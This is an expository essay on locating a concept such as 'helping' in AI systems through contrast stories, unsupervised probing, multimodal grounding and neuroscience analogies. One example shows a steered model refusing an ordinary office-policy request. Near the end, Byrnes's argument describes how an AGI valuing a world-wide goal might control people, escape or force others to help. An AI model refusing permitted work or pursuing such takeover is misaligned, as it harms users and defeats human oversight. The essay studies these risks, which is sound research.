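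Directions also settled sooner when the two sides used different words. Egoism versus altruism, which is close to helping, was among the slowest 5% of pairs in all three models. A designer will therefore probably need a fairly large set for helping. Quick convergence isn't necessarily a good sign, since it may only mean that the two sides differ in vocabulary.

Generated stories are cheap enough that she can go beyond pairs. Helping and the five rivals considered earlier, leaving fiction aside, can each be present or absent, which makes 64 combinations. At the price Scherbakov and colleagues paid, 1,000 stories for each combination would cost about $15. The main difficulty is whether a model can write a convincing story for every combination, including those in which a character obeys and earns thanks and applause but helps nobody.

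### What the directions find in ordinary text

A direction derived from generated stories might respond only to such stories. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore searched 128,000 real chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 highest-scoring texts from each source and marked the words where the direction was most active. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then judged whether any marked passage clearly expressed the concept. About half of the texts passed. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model, and nearly all had at least 16.

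This is good evidence that the directions are related to their concepts. It doesn't rule out rivals, because top-ranked texts have the same limitation here as they did for the emotion vectors. On the direction u + 0.8w, before scaling, a thanked favour scores 1.8, an unthanked favour scores 1.0, and a customer thanking a dishonest salesman scores 0.8. The top 128 texts might therefore all be thanked favours, and a judge would confirm that each one fits the concept.

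She could learn more from the middle of the ranking. If she had the judge label both helping and thanks in texts from every level, she could compare thanked favours with unthanked ones. On a good direction for helping, the two groups should score about the same. Scherbakov and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a large projection may come from "a nearby or correlated direction".

They also tried steering the models by adding a direction to their activations as they wrote. For 1,035 of the pairs, they steered the models towards one side or the other while the models answered neutral prompts. The judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the prompt and how fluent it was. At the best settings, the harmonic mean of the three ratings averaged 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. Strong steering damaged the writing.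 At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's answers were highly repetitive when it was steered towards the opposite of the named concept.

One of their examples shows how a direction can pass this test and still contain more than the target concept. A user asked for help understanding a new office policy. Without steering, Llama offered to help and asked to see the note. Steered towards terseness, it answered, "I can't help with that." The reply is terse, but it is also a refusal, and the direction may include both. Similarly, a direction for helping that included thanks would still make a model write about helping, and would probably earn high ratings.

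### The opposite helps to define the concept

Scherbakov and colleagues think the direction for a label such as "calm" depends on what it is compared with. If "calm" is compared with the average of many other emotions, most of them negative, the direction largely measures pleasant against unpleasant, while comparing it with "anxious" gives a more specific direction. They therefore treat a concept and its opposite as a single unit.

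Helping has several plausible opposites, and each would give a different direction.

| Opposite | What the two stories share | What the direction may include besides helping | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming | One person acts on another | Kindness, a pleasant tone, good outcomes of any kind | Scores the paramedic who shouts too low |
| Ignoring | Somebody in need | Contact, attention, effort | Scores a pickpocket too high |
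| Obeying | One person does something for another | Acting unasked | Scores help that somebody requested too low |

Stories about harming are the obvious comparison for stories about helping, but probably the riskiest, because the two sets also differ in pleasantness. Stories in which someone ignores a person in need control for the presence of need, which the story recipe barely does. Stories about obeying directly control for the rival concept that misled the truth probes of von Klinski and colleagues, but they can overcorrect. If every comparison story contains an order and the helping stories contain few requests, a scene will score lower for helping when someone in it follows a request.

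The designer can use all three opposites and average the results. Suppose they give the directions u + a, u + b and u + c, where a, b and c are unrelated extras, and all four vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another. Each direction alone has a cosine of 0.71 with u. Their average, u + (a + b + c)/3, has a cosine of 0.87. Averaging dilutes an extra that comes with only one opposite, but not one that comes with all three. If the helper is cheerful in every helping story and nobody is cheerful in any comparison, averaging doesn't reduce the cheerfulness component.

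### Mistakes that clean separation can hide

A designer can also end up with the wrong opposite by accident. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes a human check of contrast pairs that language models wrote for 17 concepts. Most concepts passed, but 31 raters found only 66% of the 180 pairs they read to be clean. The worst concept was moral valence, for which none of the ten rated pairs was clean. Its comparison texts were supposed to carry no moral judgement, but they described morally bad conduct. The resulting direction was stable, and removing it from the activations had a measurable effect. But it tracked good against bad instead of the intended concept, which was whether a text makes a moral judgement at all.

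No automatic measure of separation would have detected this because, as Henry points out, a probe separates opposites perfectly. If a designer contrasts helping with harming, scenes in which nobody does either will fall somewhere in the middle. A cut-off halfway between the two averages might then classify many of those scenes as helping, even though the probe made no errors on the pairs.

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, reports a cruder fault in the same collection. One of the concepts was exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data. In about 72% of its original pairs, the labels were the wrong way round, so that the text about exfiltration counted as the comparison. If d is the difference that correct labels would give, and the faulty pairs are otherwise like the rest, the result is

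0.28d − 0.72d = −0.44d.

Scaled to length one, this is the right direction with its sign reversed. Many of Henry's own measures could not have revealed the reversal, because they use the absolute value of the cosine, which ignores the sign. The sign matters most to a designer, because if she gave a high valence to a reversed direction for helping, the system would prefer plans that contain less helping.

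Partial inversion is detectable because it makes the two labelled groups overlap. Here, even a probe that tracked exfiltration perfectly would agree with the labels, or with their reverse, only about 72% of the time. Inverting *all* the labels would be undetectable this way, because the groups would separate as cleanly as before. Poor separation by a fitted probe is therefore worth investigating. Henry suspects a labelling problem with "deception" because it was the only concept on which such a probe fell short of a perfect score in all six models tested.

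The remedy is to have people read some of the pairs. With 72% of the labels inverted, the chance that ten randomly chosen pairs are all labeled correctly is about three in a million. Henry repeated the exfiltration analysis with corrected labels. Agreement among models cannot replace human readers, because those pairs came from 14 language models and were kept only when the contributing models agreed on the label.

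### Searching for the concept without labels

Labels from human readers cannot rule out the rival concept "what people would call helping", because it fits whatever labels they give. *Contrast-consistent search*, the method that Herrmann and Levinstein criticised, tries to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues designed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find what a language model treats as true. Each contrast pair combines a question with its two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true, but the method gets no label showing which.

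The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's activation on each answered question.
2. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

The training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

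L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five language models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. They also tried to mislead one of the models by beginning the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of that model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search stayed above 80%.

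To locate the concept of helping, a designer could describe a scene, ask whether the stranger helped, and add "yes" to one copy and "no" to another. Even if the method worked perfectly, the loss would not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires some labels, though they also suggest a way to choose without labels.

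### Why consistency does not pick out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every outdoor scene, and the reverse for every indoor scene. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. But the probe answers "Did the stranger help?" with yes for every outdoor scene and no for every indoor scene, whether or not the stranger helped.

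Their second theorem covers less confident probes, using a slightly corrected version of the loss. They start with any probe and any set of desired answers. For each question where the probe's answer differs from the desired one, they subtract both probabilities from one. The new probe gives all the desired answers and has exactly the same loss.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. Training might not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express most of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they gave the model film reviews, and the probe was meant to detect whether each review was positive. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by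 the added word.

In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice in the prompt, and not Alice's opinion as such. In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering wrongly whenever the subject was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, yet almost half of them made Alice's mistakes on new examples.

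A much simpler method gave similar answers. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It ignores consistency, but it agreed with contrast-consistent search more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The results probably depended mostly on the contrast pairs, and both methods seem to find whatever varies most within them.

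Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency requirements would solve the problem, because what people believe is roughly consistent too. Herrmann and Levinstein give much the same reason. So a method that uses no labels can still find "what people would call helping" instead of helping.

### Normalising within clusters

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) suggests that "Banana" could mislead the method because models also represent combinations of features. The word itself appears in both halves of a pair, so subtracting one half from the other should remove it. But the difference between the two endings might be s + r after a prompt with "Banana" and s − r after one with "Shed". The original method subtracts the average over all prompts, s, which leaves r for one word and −r for the other. A probe can be both confident and consistent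 by relying on r.

To fix this, they average the two activations in each pair, group the pairs whose averages are similar, and normalise each group separately. If the groups match the two words, the method subtracts s + r from one group and s − r from the other, which removes the distraction. The answer to the question remains because it contributes with opposite signs to the two halves of a pair, so it cancels in the average and shouldn't affect the grouping.

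On the language model Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search from 53% to 77% with random words and from 56% to 77% with Alice's stated opinion. Probes trained with labels reached 94% and 85% on the same tasks, so the repair recovers much, but not all, of the loss. It barely changed how strongly the results depended on the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues also say that it cannot separate what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would say. Their results also make the original problem look somewhat less severe, since Alice's opinion misled fewer probes than Farquhar and colleagues had found, and the experiment about companies did not replicate on any of three models.

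The repair also works less well when the distraction is correlated with the concept. The random words and Alice's opinions were unrelated to the right answers, but thanks often accompany helping. Suppose that thanks occur in 90% of the helping scenes and 10% of an equal number of others, and that the grouping puts all the scenes with thanks together. Helping contributes τ to the difference within a pair when the answer is yes, and −τ when it is no. In this group, 90% of the answers are yes, so the group's average contains 0.8τ. Subtracting it leaves only 0.2τ in each helping scene. If thanks occurred in all the helping scenes and no others, nothing would be left.

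Combined features also make it harder to balance labelled examples. Suppose that helping adds u + r to a scene with thanks and u − r to a scene without. If 90% of the scenes on both sides contain thanks, w cancels as before, but the difference in means is u + 0.8r. The difference is u only if half the scenes on each side contain thanks, so a designer should aim for that split.

### Other unsupervised methods in 2026

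Another unsupervised method, the *sparse autoencoder*, is a network that starts without any target concept and learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions in a large dictionary. Researchers then try to label the directions. Scherbakov and colleagues cite growing evidence that these dictionaries miss a model's true features and do worse than simpler methods, which is partly why they chose the concepts first and wrote stories for them.

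Balasubramanian and Feizi reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026). They gave a language-model agent a database of 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B, each with its surrounding text. The agent retrieves activations similar to the one under study, guesses what they have in common, and builds a direction from a difference in means. It can also write comparison texts that match the retrieved ones on the surface but lack the suspected concept. This method was better at detecting named concepts and at steering than both a sparse autoencoder and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The named concepts came from labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder, which one might expect to favour the autoencoder.

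The detection test included hard negatives, which are examples on the same topic that don't contain the concept. For the concept of references to JSON, a format for storing data, these were programs that manipulate data without mentioning JSON. They serve the same purpose as the example of the customer who thanks a dishonest salesman. The benchmark has no special set of positive examples that lack the usual correlates, like the example of the mechanic whose repair nobody notices.

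## Words, pictures and imagination as separate routes to one concept

A designer can balance a contrast set only for the correlates she has thought of, but she can remove some of the others by evoking the concept in more than one way. The word "helping" also evokes its spelling and the phrases it usually appears in, while a silent film of a rescue also evokes faces, hands and water. If the word and the film evoke similar patterns, neither the spelling nor the water can explain the similarity.

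This approach relies on *language grounding*, the connection between words and the things they stand for. The designer records the activation when the system encounters the concept's name, subtracts a baseline recorded from other words, and checks whether the same pattern appears when the system sees the thing without being given its name. Byrnes's idea of recording what is active when someone in a video says "human flourishing" includes only the first of these steps.

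### Naming the concept against a baseline

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, used a simple version of this method on vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. They gave the model a single word, as if a user had typed it, and averaged the activation over the word's tokens. They then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words:

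rep(w) = activation(w) − (1/100) Σ activation(baseline word).

The subtraction matters because activations for different words share a large component. Suppose this shared component has length 10, and each word adds its own component of length 1, at right angles to everything else. The activations for two unrelated words then have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the shared component reduces the cosine to 0.

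Wybitul and colleagues adapted the method from Lindsey, who asked the model to talk about the word and recorded the activation just before its reply. They instead recorded at the word itself because they were interested in early layers, where information about a word has not yet spread to later positions. When the target concept is helping, this also keeps the assistant's upcoming reply out of the recording.

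Their 100 baseline words would be a poor baseline for helping. Most are things, such as "gondola", "bacon" and "skyscraper", with a few abstract nouns such as "patience" and "justice". Hardly any name something that one person does to another, so the difference between helping and the baseline would include whatever distinguishes interactions between people in general from objects. The comparison concepts suggested for the story recipe, such as "obeying" and "thanking", would work better, and their names also end in "-ing". A single word can also be ambiguous, as "helping" can mean a portion of food, which is another reason to average over several phrasings.

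### What agreement between routes can show

Suppose the word gives the direction u + a, where u represents helping and a comes only with the word. Pictures give u + b, where b comes only with pictures. If u, a and b are orthogonal unit vectors, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5.

Now suppose that thanks, w, accompany helping in both routes. The directions become u + w + a and u + w + b, and their cosine rises to 0.67 because the routes now share a correlate of helping as well as helping itself. If both routes had captured thanks but not helping, the directions would be w + a and w + b, with a cosine of 0.5, the same as when they shared only helping. Agreement therefore shows that the routes have something in common, but the designer still has to find out what it is.

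The table shows which correlates of helping each route is likely to bring.

| Correlate | The word alone | Silent pictures | Imagined scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "help" | Yes | Only as lettering, or if the system names what it sees | Yes, if the request uses it |
| A fictional depiction | No | Often, because actors stage most filmed rescues | Yes |
| The recipient's thanks | Yes, through phrases like "thanks for your help" | Yes, as smiles and handshakes | Yes |
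| Human approval | Yes, because "helpful" is praise | Sometimes, as onlookers' faces | Often |
| Obedience | Yes, because "help me" is a request | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A pleasant tone | Yes | Often | Often |
| Somebody in need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What people would call helping | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the word with silent pictures works well for ruling out spelling and staging as confounds. It does little to rule out thanks, approval or need, because these accompany helping in real life and so appear in every medium that depicts it. Adding sound or touch as another route wouldn't change that. The designer still needs contrast sets for these correlates, which she can build within each route, for example by filming favours that nobody notices.

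The routes also overlap, because imagination usually starts from a word. In *Visual Imagery and Perception Share Neural Representations in the Alpha Frequency Band*, for instance, 38 people either looked at pictures of twelve objects or imagined the objects after hearing their names.

### Turning a word's pattern into a picture

Wybitul and colleagues constructed an image for each word rather than looking for photographs whose activations resembled the word's. They started from plain grey and adjusted the image over 600 steps so that its activation at a chosen layer pointed increasingly in the word's direction. This can easily produce meaningless textures that exploit quirks of one model. To discourage this, they built the image from components at many resolutions and kept shifting it and adding noise.

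The researchers then asked a different model, GPT-5, what each image showed, and collected ten answers. If the word was "octopus" and GPT-5 identified an octopus, the pattern for the word must have contained information about how an octopus looks.

The tests covered more than 100 concepts at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. Earlier researchers had found that text and images align only in the middle and late layers. But at layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of activities such as swimming and crying, and 30% of the celebrations. Layer 1 is the first layer of the language model, and a separate vision network has already processed the picture by then, so the result doesn't mean that words align with raw pixels.

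These figures come from questions that named the category, such as which animal the image showed. Wybitul and colleagues consider lucky guesses negligible for most categories, but with only four seasons, a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the category as a hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals, at about 45% in the earliest layers. For activities, the category closest to helping, the rate without a hint was 15% at layer 1 and 30% at layer 10. Even with hints, GPT-5 almost never recognised famous people, nationalities or tasks such as translating or refusing. These failures are hard to interpret, because the search may fail to find a good image even when the word and the pictures align.

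Recognition also collapsed at layers 15 and 20, and a simpler comparison revealed an anomaly there. Wybitul and colleagues measured how similar the words "apple" and "orange" were to 100 photographs of each fruit and to 100 images of random noise. In Gemma's early and late layers, each word was more similar to its own fruit than to the other. In the middle layers, both words were more similar to the noise than to any of the fruit. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, didn't show this anomaly. A designer who finds that "helping" resembles a film of a rescue should therefore check that "helping" resembles noise less than it resembles the film, and that "selling" resembles the film less than "helping" does.

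Many of the constructed images described the concept in writing instead of depicting it. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these images, but when GPT-5 recognised an object or a city without a hint, the image often contained text. The word for a concept can therefore appear in the picture route, which was supposed to exclude it. An image constructed from "helping" might show one person lifting another, or it might show the word "help".

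### CLIP and the written word

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an earlier example of the same problem. It learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some of CLIP's neurons respond to one subject in photographs, in drawings and in writing. One responds to spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, and to an image of the word "spider".

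Such a neuron passes the test of agreement between routes, but it can also cause mistakes. Goh and colleagues overlaid short texts on 1,000 photographs, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels, and counted how often CLIP's top answer switched to the object they chose.

| Text printed on the photograph | Object CLIP then reported | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2% |
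| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

OpenAI describes a finance neuron in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs. Activating the neuron with the string can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

People who read the word "spider" think of spiders, and a concept of helping should likewise be active both when a system reads about help and when it sees help. Responding to writing is therefore not an error in itself. CLIP's error comes at the next stage, where its classification doesn't properly account for whether the object is present or only its name is written. The designer therefore has to check that the pattern is active for both the word and the act, and that the rest of the world model distinguishes them.

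Goh and colleagues also found that these neurons respond more weakly to associated things. A neuron for morning responded to breakfast, and one for Donald Trump responded to Mike Pence. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated the Trump neuron to different degrees. At the highest levels, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump, so someone looking only at the strongest responses would have missed most of the associations.

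A model can represent a concept without having a neuron for it. OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco, although CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken there. OpenAI suspects that CLIP stores this information as a direction or in some more complicated form, and a model might store the concept of helping the same way.

### Single neurons for people and their names

The evidence from human brains comes mainly from people with epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to take part in experiments while the electrodes are in place.

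Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded 993 units in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, of eight patients. A unit is either one neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings. The researchers noted which pictures the units responded to, then showed three to eight different pictures of each of those subjects in a later session.

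- 132 units responded to at least one picture.
- 51 of these responded to varied pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.
- 8 of the 132 also responded to the written name and to no other name.

One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name. It did not respond to other people dressed as Catwoman. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later paper by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, which reports that another neuron responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name.

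Another unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The unit's response depended on what the patient believed the building was, so it could misrepresent the building, and Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues infer that each neuron probably responds to more than one thing. A patient saw only about 90 pictures in a session, so if only one person in the world could activate a given neuron, it would be very lucky to find a picture that did. Eight of the 51 units did respond to two different subjects.

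*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) reviews what else activates such neurons. One that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. Another responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, a star of the film *Airplane!*. Such associations can form within hours, after a patient sees two pictures together. They pose a problem for agreement between routes, because an associated person also has a face, a written name and a spoken one. If a neuron for helping had also come to respond to a particular nurse, it could respond to her by every route.

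Some researchers think that visual similarity explains many of these responses. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* proposes that a neuron in the medial temporal lobe responds to whatever falls within a certain region of a space of visual features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga criticise an earlier study of faces, which reached a similar conclusion, for showing each picture only once and using a weak criterion for a response. Quian Quiroga has a stake in the dispute because he led the work that made these neurons famous. But visual similarity cannot easily explain why a neuron responds to both a face and a written name, though this argument applies only to the 8 of the 132 units that responded to names.

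### Seeing and imagining

Kreiman, Koch and Fried (2000), in *Imagery neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons while patients looked at pictures and again while they imagined them. Of the neurons that were selective in both conditions, 88% had the same preferences in each. The researchers' conference abstract, Fried, Kreiman and Koch (2000), gives the counts behind this percentage. Of 276 neurons in nine patients, 22 changed their firing according to the category the patient was imagining. Six of the 22 were selective only during imagery. The other 16 were also selective during vision, and 14 of them (the 88%) preferred the same categories in both conditions.

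In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (2026), Varun Wadia and colleagues recorded from the ventral temporal cortex, which handles object recognition. They found that about 80% of the visually responsive neurons there fire in proportion to an object's projection on an axis in a space of visual features, with each neuron having its own axis. When patients imagined objects they had seen earlier, roughly 40% of the neurons reactivated with similar responses, according to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026). The researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from the recordings.

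It was also easy to tell from the neurons whether a patient was seeing an object or imagining it. So a brain can use one code for both and still distinguish them, which CLIP failed to do with objects and their names. But if only 40% of a pattern returns during imagination, a designer who evokes the concept of helping by having a system imagine it may record only part of the concept.

Seeing and imagining may also share something other than an image. Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, used functional MRI, which measures blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to compare people who can form mental images with people who can't. Each participant saw two pictures, then a number indicating which one to keep in mind. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish animals from large objects using brain activity during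 viewing, then tested it on activity after the pictures were gone. They also did the reverse. In the regions where this worked, accuracy did not differ between the groups, so the agreement between seeing and "imagining" did not depend on having a mental image.

To find out what the patterns represented, Tian and colleagues compared them with the two halves of a CLIP model, one for images and one for text. One region on the left side of the brain matched the image half, and this match was linked to the experience of imagery. Several other regions matched the text half whether or not the person had imagery. Visual and verbal knowledge are easy to confuse because a cat is more like a dog than a table in both. Likewise, if a designer finds that a system represents seen and imagined helping in similar ways, the similarity might come from what the system has learned about helping from language.

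### Reverse inference

In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticised a common argument in brain imaging, which he called *reverse inference*. Researchers observe that a region is active during some mental process, later see the same region active in another task, and conclude that the process is taking place. For example, they might infer fear from activity in the amygdala. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues found units in the amygdala that respond to particular people and objects, so its activity could have other causes, and inferring fear from it risks mistaking a correlate for the target.

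How much an active pattern tells us depends on how often it is active without the process, and on how common the process is. Suppose that a pattern is active in 90% of scenes with helping and in 20% of scenes without. In a contrast set where half the scenes show helping, an active pattern indicates helping 82% of the time:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

If only one scene in twenty shows helping, as might be true of ordinary life, the figure falls to

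0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.19.

The pattern is the same in both cases, but in ordinary life four out of five of its activations would be false alarms. A balanced contrast set helps find a direction, but it makes that direction look more reliable than it is.

Reverse inference is especially weak when it concerns whole regions. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, point out that a region can be active during two tasks because it contains two intermingled groups of neurons, one for each. *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex* gives the example of a region that was active both when people saw objects and when they imagined them, but represented different features of the objects in each case.

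Kaplan and colleagues recommend training a classifier on one route and testing it on another, as Tian and colleagues later did. For instance, a classifier trained to identify six objects from the brain's response to their sounds could also identify them from the response to silent videos. This should fail if the two routes relied on unrelated groups of neurons.

Two of their cautions apply to a designer who tries this with the concept of helping. The first is to keep the routes strictly separate. They describe a study that trained on three of four formats (spoken names, sounds, printed names and photographs) and tested on the fourth. The training could include both names and pictures, so the study's success did not clearly show transfer between hearing and sight. The second caution is to test in both directions. A classifier trained on imagined hand actions could identify performed ones,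 but one trained on performed actions failed on imagined ones.

Cross-classification does not eliminate shared correlates. A classifier that had learned to detect thanks instead of the target concept from speech would probably recognise thanks in silent films too, and would score well on both.

### Evidence on abstract concepts

Nearly all of these recordings concern people, places and objects. Helping has no typical shape and depends on what one person needs and what another does about it, so a method that locates the concept of Halle Berry may not locate that of helping.

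Emotions are a somewhat closer comparison. Kaplan and colleagues describe a study by Peelen and others in which an emotion evoked similar patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior superior temporal sulcus whether people saw it in a face, saw it in a body posture or heard it in a voice. But a frightened face and a frightened voice are both signs of fear, so the shared pattern could represent either fear itself or a person showing it.

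*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports that some single neurons in the left prefrontal cortex are also selective for the meanings of words when people listen to speech. Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that general knowledge depends mainly on the neocortex, with the anterior temporal lobe as a hub that combines information from the senses and language. The front of this hub appears to represent abstract concepts, but there are few single-neuron recordings from that area.

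If they are right, the concept of helping probably depends more on this network than on the sparse neurons that respond to actresses. In their account, those neurons support memory for events by linking items that happened to occur together. A designer who looked for the general concept of helping among similar units in a brain-like AGI might instead find a record of particular helpers and occasions.

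### Putting a pattern into words

A designer with a candidate pattern can also work backwards to the words it corresponds to, using a *lens*, a method that translates an activation into a ranked list of tokens. Single tokens may be too crude, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows with a language model reading a description of a black hole. The lens returns "black", which would fit black coffee equally well. Similarly, a lens that returns "help" would leave open whether the pattern stands for helping a stranger, a help desk or a "Help wanted" sign.

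Concept Lens works in two stages. It first takes tokens from the lens's list as possible first words and has the model complete them into candidate phrases that suit the text. It then scores each candidate separately. For each one, it prompts the model to keep the phrase in mind while reading an unrelated sentence about the capital of France, and records the activation during that sentence. It subtracts the usual background and compares the result with the original activation.

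The scoring stage can also be used to evoke a concept. A designer could apply it to "helping a stranger" and make the recording at words unrelated to helping. This should reduce the influence of the phrase's spelling, but not of its associations. To check that such recordings preserve a concept, Gong and colleagues split 500 ordinary words into fragments, such as "air" and "port", and compared each result with the model's own directions for the whole words. The right word ranked first at least 98% of the time in all five models, compared with at most 67% for methods that used only the fragments' directions.

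The researchers then tested the whole method on 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it. With the better of two lenses, the right concept was among the top ten entries 54.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that relied on a fixed list. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates by hand, the figure rose to between 80% and 99%. Most failures therefore occur because the right phrase is not among the candidates. A designer should add the rivals to "helping" by hand, including "being thanked" and "doing as one is told", because they can't outrank it unless they are candidates too.

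Other methods insert the activation into a new prompt and let the model describe it freely. These descriptions can be fluent but wrong. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the activation. For instance, a model might begin with "helping" and continue with "hand" only because the two words often occur together.

Even an accurate description may not distinguish helping from "what people would call helping", since people use the same name for both. A description also depends on the model's knowledge of language, so it shares many correlates with a direction recorded at a word. If the designer records a direction at the word "helping" and the model describes it as "helping", she has learned little. The same description would be better evidence if the direction came from silent films. For a direction that came from a word, she would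 learn more by constructing an image and seeing what it shows.

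## Helping done by others and helping done by oneself

When the system is shown a video or story of one person helping another, the pattern this evokes is at best its concept of people helping people. The designer usually wants the system to care about its own conduct too. Byrnes calls this the *first-person problem*, and he regards it as an open question whether labelled examples of other people's conduct can produce preferences about the system's own.

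Byrnes gives the example of a video in which Alice deceives Bob. If an AGI learned from such videos to dislike being deceptive itself, he would congratulate its owner. If it learned to dislike deception by anyone, he would want the owner to shut it off before it escaped and killed everybody. An aversion to its own lies only limits what a system does, but an aversion to everyone's lies is a goal for the whole world, which a powerful system could pursue by controlling or removing the people who might lie. A system that counts all lies equally will even tell one lie to prevent ten by other people, while a system that objects only to its own lies will not.

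The same applies to helping. Under Byrnes's additive picture, a high valence on helping in general would give the system some reason to help, because the thought "I will carry this man's suitcase" contains helping. But it would give the system just as much reason to make other people help, perhaps by force.

Byrnes concedes that first-person preferences lead people to compete for credit, avoid blame and excuse harm that they merely allowed. He still wants early AGIs to have these preferences. An AGI that minded harm much more when the harm was its own fault would probably be cautious and do nothing when in doubt.

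"Human flourishing" largely avoids the first-person problem because it describes how people's lives go, whoever is responsible, so videos of other people are the right kind of example. "I am being helpful" specifies who acts. Byrnes says that without very good interpretability, the only way to find the pattern for this concept is to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful and record what is active. But the AGI's actions don't reveal whether it is sincere.

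The concept of flourishing is easier to locate, but a system that pursued it would have a goal for the whole world, like the system that dislikes everyone's lies. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes concludes that an AGI also needs dispositions such as honesty and sincere helpfulness, which in people depend on pride in oneself.

### One pattern for whoever is speaking

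Whether a pattern from stories applies to the system's own behavior depends on how the system distinguishes itself from others. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant and assigned each speaker an emotion at random, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then computed four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the model was reading.

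| | On the person's turns | On the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| The person's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But the vectors for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger were nearly orthogonal, so a high score on one gives almost no information about the other. The 171 emotions were still arranged in much the same way in both sets.

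Neither set was specific to the assistant. The researchers got very similar vectors when they called the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", both with the bare dialogue and with the assistant telling it as a story. So Claude seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other one, and the assistant becomes the "other speaker" when the user's turn begins. One likely reason is that a language model first learns to continue all kinds of text and only later learns to play one character. Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out that Claude also has assistant-specific patterns they didn't find.

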